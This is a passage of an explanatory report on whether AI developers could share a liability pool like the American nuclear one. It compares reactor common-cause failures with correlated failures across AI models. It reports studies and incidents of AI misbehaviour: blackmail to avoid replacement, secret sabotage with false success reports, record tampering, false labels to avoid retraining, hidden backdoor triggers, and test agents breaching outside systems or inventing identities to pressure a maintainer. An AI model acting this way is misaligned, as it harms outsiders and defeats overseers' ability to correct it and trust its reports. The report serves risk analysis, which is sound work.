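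The American estimates come from a database of component failures. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how analysts build it. Two people read and code each failure report, judging how badly each component had degraded, how close together the failures came and how likely they were to share a cause. A risk analyst and outside experts then check the results, but the classification still depends on engineering judgment. The analysts combine the counts with an industry-wide starting estimate, because many types of equipment have too few failures to support their own. The estimates also depend on the period chosen. Successive updates dropped the data from before 1985, then before 1991 and then before 1997, because shared failures had been much more common in the earlier years.

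The Commission's analysts now mostly use alpha factors, which count failure events instead of failed components. For a pair of motor-driven pumps, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give a 1.07 percent chance that a failure to start involves both pumps. Each such event contains two pump failures, so about 2.1 percent of individual pump failures are shared, which is the equivalent of β. The chance that both pumps fail depends strongly on the cause:

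| Cause of the pump's failure to start | Chance that both pumps fail |
|---|---|
| All causes | 1.07% |
| Design, manufacturing or installation | 1.52% |
| Human error | 1.94% |
| Environment, such as debris or heat | 3.47% |

The database recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about three. Having fewer events is good for safety but makes β harder to estimate.

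These figures describe duplicate equipment inside one reactor, and the Commission collects the data reactor by reactor, so none of them is a β for a pool of reactors. Ma and colleagues expect the dependence between neighboring reactors to be weaker in most cases, but the study to measure it for diesel generators, pumps and water strainers was still only planned in July 2026. It would cover reactors on the same site, while a pool's exposure also depends on causes that affect reactors at different sites.

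### Three meltdowns from one tsunami

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 meters high flooded the site, whose defenses were designed for a wave of less than 6 meters. The water disabled nearly all the generators and much of the electrical equipment, most of which stood in low-lying buildings. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 lost cooling and melted down over the next four days. Reactor 4 had no fuel in its core, but its building exploded because hydrogen from reactor 3 leaked in through shared ventilation pipes. Reactors 5 and 6 survived because one air-cooled generator kept running.

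The tsunami reached several nuclear plants but caused meltdowns only at Fukushima Daiichi. At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometers to the south, one power line survived and workers laid emergency cables to restore cooling. The Onagawa plant to the north stood on higher ground and shut down safely.

Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The three at Fukushima melted down in the same week, so the site is a better unit than the reactor for judging independence. The 94 operating American reactors are at 54 sites, so the nuclear pool contains fewer separate risks than its 95 assessments suggest, though still about ten times as many as a pool of five AI developers.

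### Shared defects that harm nobody

A defect can also affect many reactors at different sites without causing an accident. In late 2021, EDF, the utility that operates all of France's power reactors, found cracks near welds in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant during a scheduled inspection. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF found the same problem at other plants, mainly in its newer designs, and by May 2022 it had shut down 12 of its 56 reactors for inspection or repair. French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, partly because of maintenance the pandemic had delayed.

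The pipes did not fail and no member of the public suffered harm, so a liability pool like the American one would have paid nothing. The loss fell on EDF and on the people who had to buy more expensive electricity. Many reactors can therefore share a defect and still have independent accidents, if someone finds the defect in time. Correlated accidents are the main risk to a liability pool, while an insurer that covers lost output is also exposed to shared defects that cause no accident.

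Shutdowns still affect a liability pool indirectly, because they reduce its members' income. After Fukushima, Japan's other reactors closed for inspections and did not restart, and by May 2012 none was running. The plant's owner could not pay the victims on its own, so the government provided finance and created a body that collects contributions from all the country's nuclear operators. The other operators had to help pay for the accident while their own reactors were idle. The American assessment could also fall due while operators' reactors were idle, if regulators closed reactors of the same design after an accident.

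### Two accidents close together

Price-Anderson limits what reactor owners owe for each accident separately, and under the Code of Federal Regulations the yearly limit is also per accident. After accidents at two sites in the same year, an owner could therefore owe, per reactor, up to $49.4 million each year and $316 million in total. The pool could raise twice as much as after one accident, but the money would come from the same companies.

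The statute, which OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* reproduces, allows for the strain this would cause. The Commission may reduce the yearly payment if more than one accident happens in a calendar year, or if the full amount would cause undue hardship to an owner of several reactors or its customers. The owner must pay the difference later, with interest. If the yearly limits leave too little money for valid claims, the Commission must seek an advance from Congress or, with its approval, borrow from the Treasury. Owners repay the advance through later assessments, up to their limits.

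The protection against owners who fail to pay is weaker. Under the 1977 standard policy, the insurers cover unpaid assessments only up to $23.25 million for one accident and $46.5 million for all accidents combined. The Commission's power to guarantee the payments and then recover the money from the owner matters much more.

The limit is less clear if several reactors at one site fail together. The Congressional Research Service's figure of $47.8 billion for three reactors assumes three full assessments. But the 1977 policy treats damage from radioactive material released by several reactors as a single "common nuclear occurrence", and the standard indemnity agreement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also deems a common occurrence to be one nuclear incident. On that reading, only one assessment would be due and the limit would stay at about $16.3 billion. The Commission or a court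 would have to decide between the two readings, and more than $31 billion in compensation could depend on the decision. Either limit would be far below the damage to the public from Fukushima, which media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put at more than $90 billion.

### What keeps reactor losses apart

Much of the independence between nuclear accidents comes from the distance between sites. American reactors are on sites in 28 states, and no single flood or earthquake could strike more than a few of them. So if a natural disaster destroyed every reactor on one site, the rest of the pool could still pay.

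Containment limits the size of each loss. About half of the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the thick concrete building around the reactor kept in nearly all of the radiation, which helps explain why the public's claims were so small. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building. Containment also makes it less likely that one accident will force a neighboring reactor's operators to leave, although shared pipes can bypass it, as the hydrogen explosion at Fukushima's reactor 4 showed.

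The pool is also safer when owners have time to act on a problem at one reactor before it causes accidents at others. Corrosion usually takes years to become dangerous, so EDF could shut down other reactors after it found cracks in one. Owners have not always used that time well. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the staff mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Three Mile Island had a reactor from the same manufacturer, but its operators never received a clear warning, and 18 months later they made the same mistake under worse conditions.

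After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the other operating Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down for changes, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to share lessons from accidents. Both measures worked because a stuck valve or a cracked pipe affects different plants at different times, which leaves time to fix the others. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami hit several reactors at once, so the operators had no time to apply lessons from one to the rest.

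## Why models from different developers fail alike

Distance usually keeps an accident at one nuclear reactor from affecting others. AI models have no comparable separation, and several companies build them from similar materials with similar methods. Companies that work separately might still make different mistakes, and software researchers tested a version of this idea forty years ago.

### Separate programmers with the same mistakes

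Some engineers wanted to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program independently. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority's answer, which protects against a mistake only if most versions do not share it. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

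Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared their results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

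Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and the same Irvine program failed on every one of those inputs. By chance, the two would have shared less than one failure.

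The students had misunderstood the same things. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one missed a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

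Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may catch the faults peculiar to one program and leave those caused by the hard parts of the problem, where many programmers make mistakes. If so, two well-tested products would have few faults, but would share a larger proportion of them. The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little experience, so the result may not apply to other software. But AI developers have much more in common than the students, who shared little beyond a specification.

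### Overlapping web data

Developers first pretrain a language model, adjusting it to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, which every developer collects from, though each filters it differently and adds books, licensed archives and private data. The leading companies do not publish their full training data, so outsiders cannot measure how much it overlaps, but the overlap is probably large.

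A mistake that is common on the web can therefore appear in every company's model, and the same may be true of dangerous behavior. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites research on models that began to misbehave broadly after further training on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The researchers traced the behavior to internal representations of "evil" personas that the models had acquired in pretraining.

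An attacker could plant web pages that train a model to misbehave when it encounters a certain phrase. If several developers included those pages in their training data, the same phrase might trigger all their models. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a hidden trigger, so developers could not count on such training to remove one from their own models.

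*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Stanford University's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Nearly every pair agreed more often than random choice would predict.

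Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated some of the matches by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two students who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues also did not examine the models' training data, so the agreement they found is consistent with overlapping data causing shared mistakes but does not prove it.

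*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, which is now an old model, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of members, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people would be equivalent to about two. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, but removing the suspect questions left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

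### Similar training methods

After pretraining, most developers train the model on examples of good answers and then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that an evaluator prefers. Kim and colleagues tested which features of two models predict that they will choose the same wrong answer. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a base architecture (the underlying design of the network) added 7.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and coming from the same company added 6.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

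More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. When two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74 percent. This would be expected from Knight and Leveson's explanation, since better models have already stopped making easy mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models improve. In a preliminary analysis, it linked part of the trend to instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow requests.

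Studies of newer models have mostly found the same thing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers, a job that developers increasingly give to AI. On a standard benchmark, the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's own Gemini judges, so a second opinion from another company was on average no more independent than one from another Gemini. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were more accurate than a group of openly available models, but their average error correlation was also 0.36 higher.

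*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often an entire group fails, which matters more to a pool than how pairs behave. All 15 frontier models in one group were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions in a mixed set and the same 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3 percent of each. A standard statistical model that uses only the average correlation between pairs, which was 0.46 in the first set and 0.38 in the second, predicted that all 15 would fail on about half a question and one question, respectively. The gap remained when the comparison used only one model from each company.

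Kousky and Cooke warned insurers about this tail dependence. A planner who measured only how pairs of developers fail together would underestimate how often they all fail at once.

A developer can also train its model on the output of another company's model, which is often cheaper than paying people to write good answers. The new model then learns the older one's mistakes along with its skills, and outsiders may never find out. Kim and colleagues found two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, that were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. They knew of no public statement linking the two models. Whatever the reason, a customer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

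*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, and correlations of about 0.90 within a cluster of weaker models. This contradicts the finding that better models share more of their errors. But with only 62 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.12 is wide, running from about −0.13 to 0.36.

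*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a well-known claim that models write alike even when a request has no single right answer. The main example given for that claim was that models' metaphors about time fall into just two groups, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the data contradict this. They also objected that the original researchers compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes any set of answers to the same prompt look uniform. Some similarity remained in their reanalysis, and they left open whether the effect is real. Their criticism concerns style and variety, so it does not apply to the studies of wrong answers.

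### What test errors cannot measure

The managers of a pool need to know β, the share of its members' catastrophe risk that comes from common causes. Agreement on test errors does not measure β, because a correlation of 0.42 between errors on a benchmark is compatible with any value of β from zero to one.

The 60 percent figure on Helm is how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. A pool can run short whenever several members cause a catastrophe in the same year, even if their mistakes differ. The error correlations are more relevant because they measure whether models fail on the same questions. But these are everyday failures, and a catastrophe may depend on something that no benchmark covers. For example, six companies' models could make identical mistakes in chemistry while the main danger came from each company's own security lapses, or the models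 could differ on every test but share a hidden trigger for failure.

In a benchmark, every model gets the same questions. In ordinary use, models from several companies fail together only if something triggers a shared weakness in all of them at about the same time, and a wrong answer usually harms nobody until a person or a machine acts on it. An error in a benchmark's answer key can also make several good models appear to fail together.

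The test results still make it hard to assume that β is zero. Models built by different companies, with different staff and even different designs, have not made independent errors where researchers could measure them. Anyone who claims that catastrophic failures would be independent has to explain why they would differ from the measured errors.

### Similar safety techniques

Overlap in safety techniques is probably more dangerous than overlap in knowledge, because these techniques are supposed to stop a capable model from causing harm. The most common is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. A variant replaces the people with an AI evaluator that follows written rules. A third approach, weak-to-strong training, uses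 a weaker system to supervise a more capable one.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including these three, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They found that RLHF and its two relatives share five of the seven:

- The model's abilities grow very quickly, or far beyond those of its evaluators.
- Early in training, the model learns to pretend that it accepts its developers' goals.
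- Narrow training on something harmful makes it misbehave broadly, as in the insecure code experiments.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalizes badly to new situations.

The second and third techniques are also vulnerable to collusion between the AI being trained and the AI judging it. None of the three has the remaining weakness of potentially costing so much that developers will not use it.

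The cheap techniques share weaknesses, and competing companies have strong reasons to prefer them. In Dung and Mai's analysis, two expensive proposals avoid most of the five weaknesses. One is to build an AI that answers questions but does not pursue goals. The other is to have people break each task into pieces that weaker systems can handle. Dung and Mai doubt that private developers will pay for either, because they would fall behind their rivals.

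Two intermediate options are debate, in which models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. Their weaknesses are largely different, so combining them might cover almost all of the seven conditions, but nobody has yet shown debate working in a leading model.

Dung and Mai considered a single AI system with several layers of protection. Like a reactor's duplicate pumps, the layers help much less if they share weaknesses, so shared weaknesses within a company make a catastrophe there more likely. If every company uses the same set of techniques, these weaknesses also raise β, because a condition that defeats the set at one company can defeat it at the others.

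This analysis rests on argument rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and uncertain. They also leave out monitoring, testing and other controls applied after training, which may differ more between companies. Companies do not fully disclose which techniques they use. For instance, Dung and Mai could not establish whether the OpenAI models in the insecure code experiments had been trained with AI feedback.

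### Blackmail in a simulated company

Researchers can also test models from several developers in the same situation. The best-known comparison is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent. According to the newsletter summary *Good Models, Bad Choices*, the study covered 16 models from seven developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

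In one test, each model managed email for a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industry. It then read messages showing that the company was changing direction, that a newer system would replace the model, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic's researchers argued that this consistency across developers suggested a more fundamental risk than a problem with one company's approach.

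The full range was much wider. According to iAfrica, a news site, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick used blackmail in only 12 percent of runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did so in 9 percent and 1 percent. These low figures come from modified versions of the test, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. The researchers modified it for o3 and o4-mini because both had misread the original. Still, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, had rates of 80 and 1 percent. The model seems to have mattered at least as much as its developer.

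The researchers deliberately left the models a choice between failing and doing harm. When they removed the threat and the conflict of goals, the models behaved harmlessly with one exception. The study found a weakness under pressure that models from many developers shared, but it could not show how often real work would create that pressure.

### Current models in the same scenarios

For the 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran 20 simulations per model, using newer models and new scenarios. In one, the model works for an AI company and has objected on ethical grounds to an experiment that its managers insist on. In another, it is an assistant on the laptop of a company founder who has paid himself $35,000 and wants the records to hide it. The table gives the number of runs out of 20, with a range for developers with several models in the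 test.

| Developer | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Interfered openly without permission | Tampered with the founder's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 2–13 | 0–8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 5–7 | 13–17 |
| Google | 0–11 | 8 | 0–13 |
| xAI | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro committed almost all of the secret sabotage. In the case that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when a manager asked directly. Every model they tested interfered openly at least once. Record tampering was common in models from four of the six developers and rare in most of Anthropic's models. Google's three models ranged from none to 13 runs with tampering.

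Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. Twenty runs is a small sample, and they had refined each scenario against particular models, so a low rate may only mean that nobody found a version that would affect that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so its behavior may not carry over to real work.

One flaw appeared to be specific to a single developer. Lynch and colleagues showed models a transcript in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions, and asked them to label whether it had complied. They also told the models that developers would use any "non-compliant" label to train future models not to refuse in this way. Five of Anthropic's Claude models falsely answered that the AI had complied in 62 to 86 percent of attempts. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did so in 1 to 14 percent.

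When the researchers reversed the consequence so that the false label would discourage refusals, the rate for Claude Mythos Preview fell from 86 to 17 percent. All the transcripts showed a Claude model refusing for reasons Claude models tend to care about, so another company's models might fail a similar test built around their own concerns. The flaw could also spread if a developer used Claude to grade another model's training examples, which would build Claude's bias into that model.

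The differences in these results suggest that one weakness would be severe in some companies' models and mild in others, unlike the all-or-nothing causes in the common-shock model, so some pool members would probably still be able to pay. But even a model that misbehaves in only 1 percent of dangerous situations will do so many times if customers run it in thousands of them.

Developers also change their models. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against the original blackmail behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published detailed rules for how their models should behave, while Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. If companies fix their models at different times and to different standards, the models will tend to have different flaws, at least until the companies adopt one another's fixes.

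### Two developers' models in one British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

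AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

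Models from two competing developers crossed the same line in the same week, Mythos 5 in about 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3 percent. The other five models did not cross it in their 44 runs combined, an average of about nine runs each. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would get through nine runs without an incident about three times in four.

The ten runs were not fully independent either, so they contain fewer than ten separate failures. One agent posted public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

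AISI attributes part of the behavior to its own setup, which it used for both companies' models. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need that instruction, which was wrong for models from at least two developers.

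In ordinary use, each developer runs its own classifiers, which would stand between a flaw like this and the public. A pool would benefit if those classifiers failed in different ways, but AISI's test could not show whether they do, because AISI had turned them off.

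## Shared hardware, software and testing firms

Frontier developers also buy chips, rent data centers, borrow software and hire testers, often from the same few firms that serve most of the industry. If a supplier stops delivering, developers lose income, but the public gains no claim against them. A faulty product or service from one supplier, however, can lead several developers to harm outsiders in the same year, as happened on a small scale in 2026.

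### Chips and data centers

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI rely heavily on them. Google trains Gemini mainly on its own TPUs, and Amazon designs a chip called Trainium. Fortune (2025) describes these chips, and Microsoft's, as a hedge against Nvidia's dominance. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it trains and runs Claude on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, partly to make its service more resilient. Chinese developers increasingly use Huawei's chips because American export controls limit what Nvidia can sell them. A security flaw in one chip design would therefore leave some developers unaffected and affect only part of Anthropic's computing power.

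There is less variety among manufacturers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google. Amazon has used TSMC, Marvell and Intel in the past, but did not say who makes the Trainium3 chip it announced in December 2025. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026. The prospectus describes the company's dependence on TSMC as a significant vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An earthquake, a blockade or a trade restriction could cut off chip supplies to nearly every developer outside China.

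A liability pool would owe nothing for such an interruption. Data centers that already have their chips would keep working, so the shortage would affect developers gradually. But it would slow the growth of every member's income, much as the closure of Japan's reactors after Fukushima weakened the companies that had to help pay for the accident.

The same few firms also own much of the computing power. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic also relies on Google and Microsoft. OpenAI rents capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Google runs Gemini in its own data centers, and Meta has built many of its own. An intruder who broke into a large cloud provider might be able to steal several customers' models, while Google's own models would be exposed only to a break-in at Google.

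Some members of a pool would also be one another's suppliers, customers and shareholders. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036. It has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which develops xAI's Grok models, up to $120.5 billion to use Nvidia chips until 2029. Those payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. If a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, SpaceXAI would lose a customer worth about $37 billion a year just as the pool asked it to help compensate the victims.

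Google and Amazon are shareholders in Anthropic as well as suppliers and resellers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so they would lose money on their shares too. The same article puts Anthropic's commitments for chips and servers since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Anthropic must pay them however its business does, which leaves less for an assessment. The six-company example assumed that one member's disaster leaves the others as rich as before, but these contracts make that doubtful even when the disaster doesn't involve a shared flaw.

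### Borrowed software and bought data

A company that has trained a model needs an inference server, the software that runs the model and returns its answers. Several popular inference servers are open source, so anyone may read, use and copy their code. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported finding the same unsafe way of handling network messages in inference software from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Modular and in two widely used open-source projects, vLLM and SGLang. An attacker who could send messages to an affected server might have been able to take control of it.

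The flaw had spread partly because programmers copied code from one another. SGLang's faulty file came from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both. Meta had fixed its own version in October 2024, but Oligo was still finding unfixed copies in other projects the following year. Knight and Leveson's students, by contrast, made the same mistakes without seeing one another's work.

The case does not show that every frontier developer was exposed. xAI has used SGLang, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write much of the software that serves their best models and publish little about it. Researchers also found and reported the flaw, which gave the projects' maintainers time to repair it, as EDF had time to repair its pipes.

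In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program call models from many developers. Mercor, a startup that pays specialists to write and grade training examples, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Mercor's clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data.

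A single altered library thus exposed a vendor that held confidential material from several competing developers. The danger in this case was theft, which harms the developers more than the public. Tampering would be worse for a pool, because an intruder who altered the examples instead of copying them could give several companies' models the same fault, and the companies might not notice until after release.

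Developers can change data vendors more easily than they can change chip suppliers. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, then a leading data-labeling firm, in June 2025, OpenAI stopped working with Scale and Google reportedly planned to do the same. They left to protect their secrets from a competitor, but this also spread the work among more vendors.

Ordinary office software can be a shared weakness too. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #192*, OpenAI and Anthropic both do much of their work on the messaging service Slack, and in 2026 security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' products. The break-in did no major damage because the testers were there to find weaknesses.

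### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the main Chinese developers have published models there, although the leading American companies do not publish their most capable ones there.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards when the models compromised parts of its own research systems and parts of Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that OpenAI later counted four compromised services in total. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600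 actions by the agents.

A pool would treat this as one member's failure, but the victim was a supplier to the rest of the industry. If an intruder altered a popular dataset on such a site, the change could affect every developer that trained on it, so one company's accident could cause later accidents at several others. An intruder could also harm the many smaller businesses that download models from the site, and their insurers would then face many claims from one event.

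### One testing firm and four developers

Developers hire outside firms to test how well a new model can hack, so they can add safeguards before release. Few firms can do this work. One is Irregular, which Dan Lahav founded in Tel Aviv in 2023. It has about 45 employees and has raised about $80 million, according to *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* in The Indian Express.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed in 2026 that a model had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests that Irregular ran:

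| Developer | Date of disclosure | Models | Outside organizations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | 3 |
| OpenAI | August 4 | Not named | 1 |
| Meta | August 5 | Muse Spark 1.1, according to press reports | 1 |
| Google | September 18 | Gemini | 3 |

The stated cause each time was that Irregular had misconfigured its test environment, leaving models connected to the internet when they should have been cut off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three of its breaches involved Irregular's environment, and attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had told it of related incidents involving the same environment at other developers. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's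 problem was the "exact same" one that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Pardesi and Dey (2026) in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*. Irregular confirmed the same about Google, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

The error lasted for months. Anthropic's earliest breach was in April and Google's were in May, but Anthropic found its own only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Two of the three organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the last public disclosure came seven weeks after the first.

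The table's last column adds up to eight, but there were probably fewer victims. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's staff invented a company name for one test without realizing that it matched a real website, and that models from several of the firm's customers then attacked that site. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a breach that fits this account. If all three breached the same website, one victim would have had claims against three developers, and a court would have had to divide the damage among them.

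Irregular traces every disclosure to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different ones. Both accounts could be right about the underlying fault if the same network error affected several tests. In November 2026, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

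Outsiders have little to check these accounts against. On August 7, when three of the four developers had come forward, The Record reported that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. After Irregular published its own account, a critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." The SC Media column argues that testing firms should record the configuration of every run, so that a firm that finds an error months later can tell which customers it affected. A pool would need such records too, to tell whether an error had caused losses for one member or for four.

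### How a rare error reached four companies

Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's rate was six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, although that total includes tests by other evaluators. An error this rare can still affect almost every customer, because each customer's models go through thousands of runs. If the chance is one in 10,000 per run and the runs are independent, a customer with 10,000 runs has a 63 percent chance of at least one incident. With 50,000 runs, the chance is more than 99 percent.

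Sharing a tester made it much more likely that several companies would be exposed at once. Suppose each testing firm has a 5 percent chance of making this kind of error in a given year. If four developers use four separate firms, the chance that all four are exposed in the same year is 0.05 to the fourth power, or about one in 160,000. If they all use the same firm, the chance is one in 20. Each developer's own risk is the same in both cases, as it was in the common-shock model when β changed. The 5 percent figure is invented, but the comparison holds for any small chance.

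A similar error at separate firms might also have led to fewer breaches if the models had behaved differently. Irregular believes that most frontier models would have found the website easy to break into, which fits the evidence that models from different developers fail in similar ways. But Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognizing that the target was real, while Anthropic's newer research model stopped. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

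Of the five most likely members of an American pool, only xAI has reported no breach in Irregular's tests. Each of the other four could have found the error on its own by checking its tests' internet connection or reading the logs more closely, as Anthropic acknowledges about itself, but none did so for about three months. Duplicate checks help only if the checkers do not all trust the same assurance.

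Evaluators other than Irregular have had this problem. Two developers' models overstepped the limits of AISI's cybersecurity test, and according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. In that small instance, one developer's failure made another's easier. In October 2026, agents in tests involving another firm, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that they reached no private data.

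### Small losses and a small supplier

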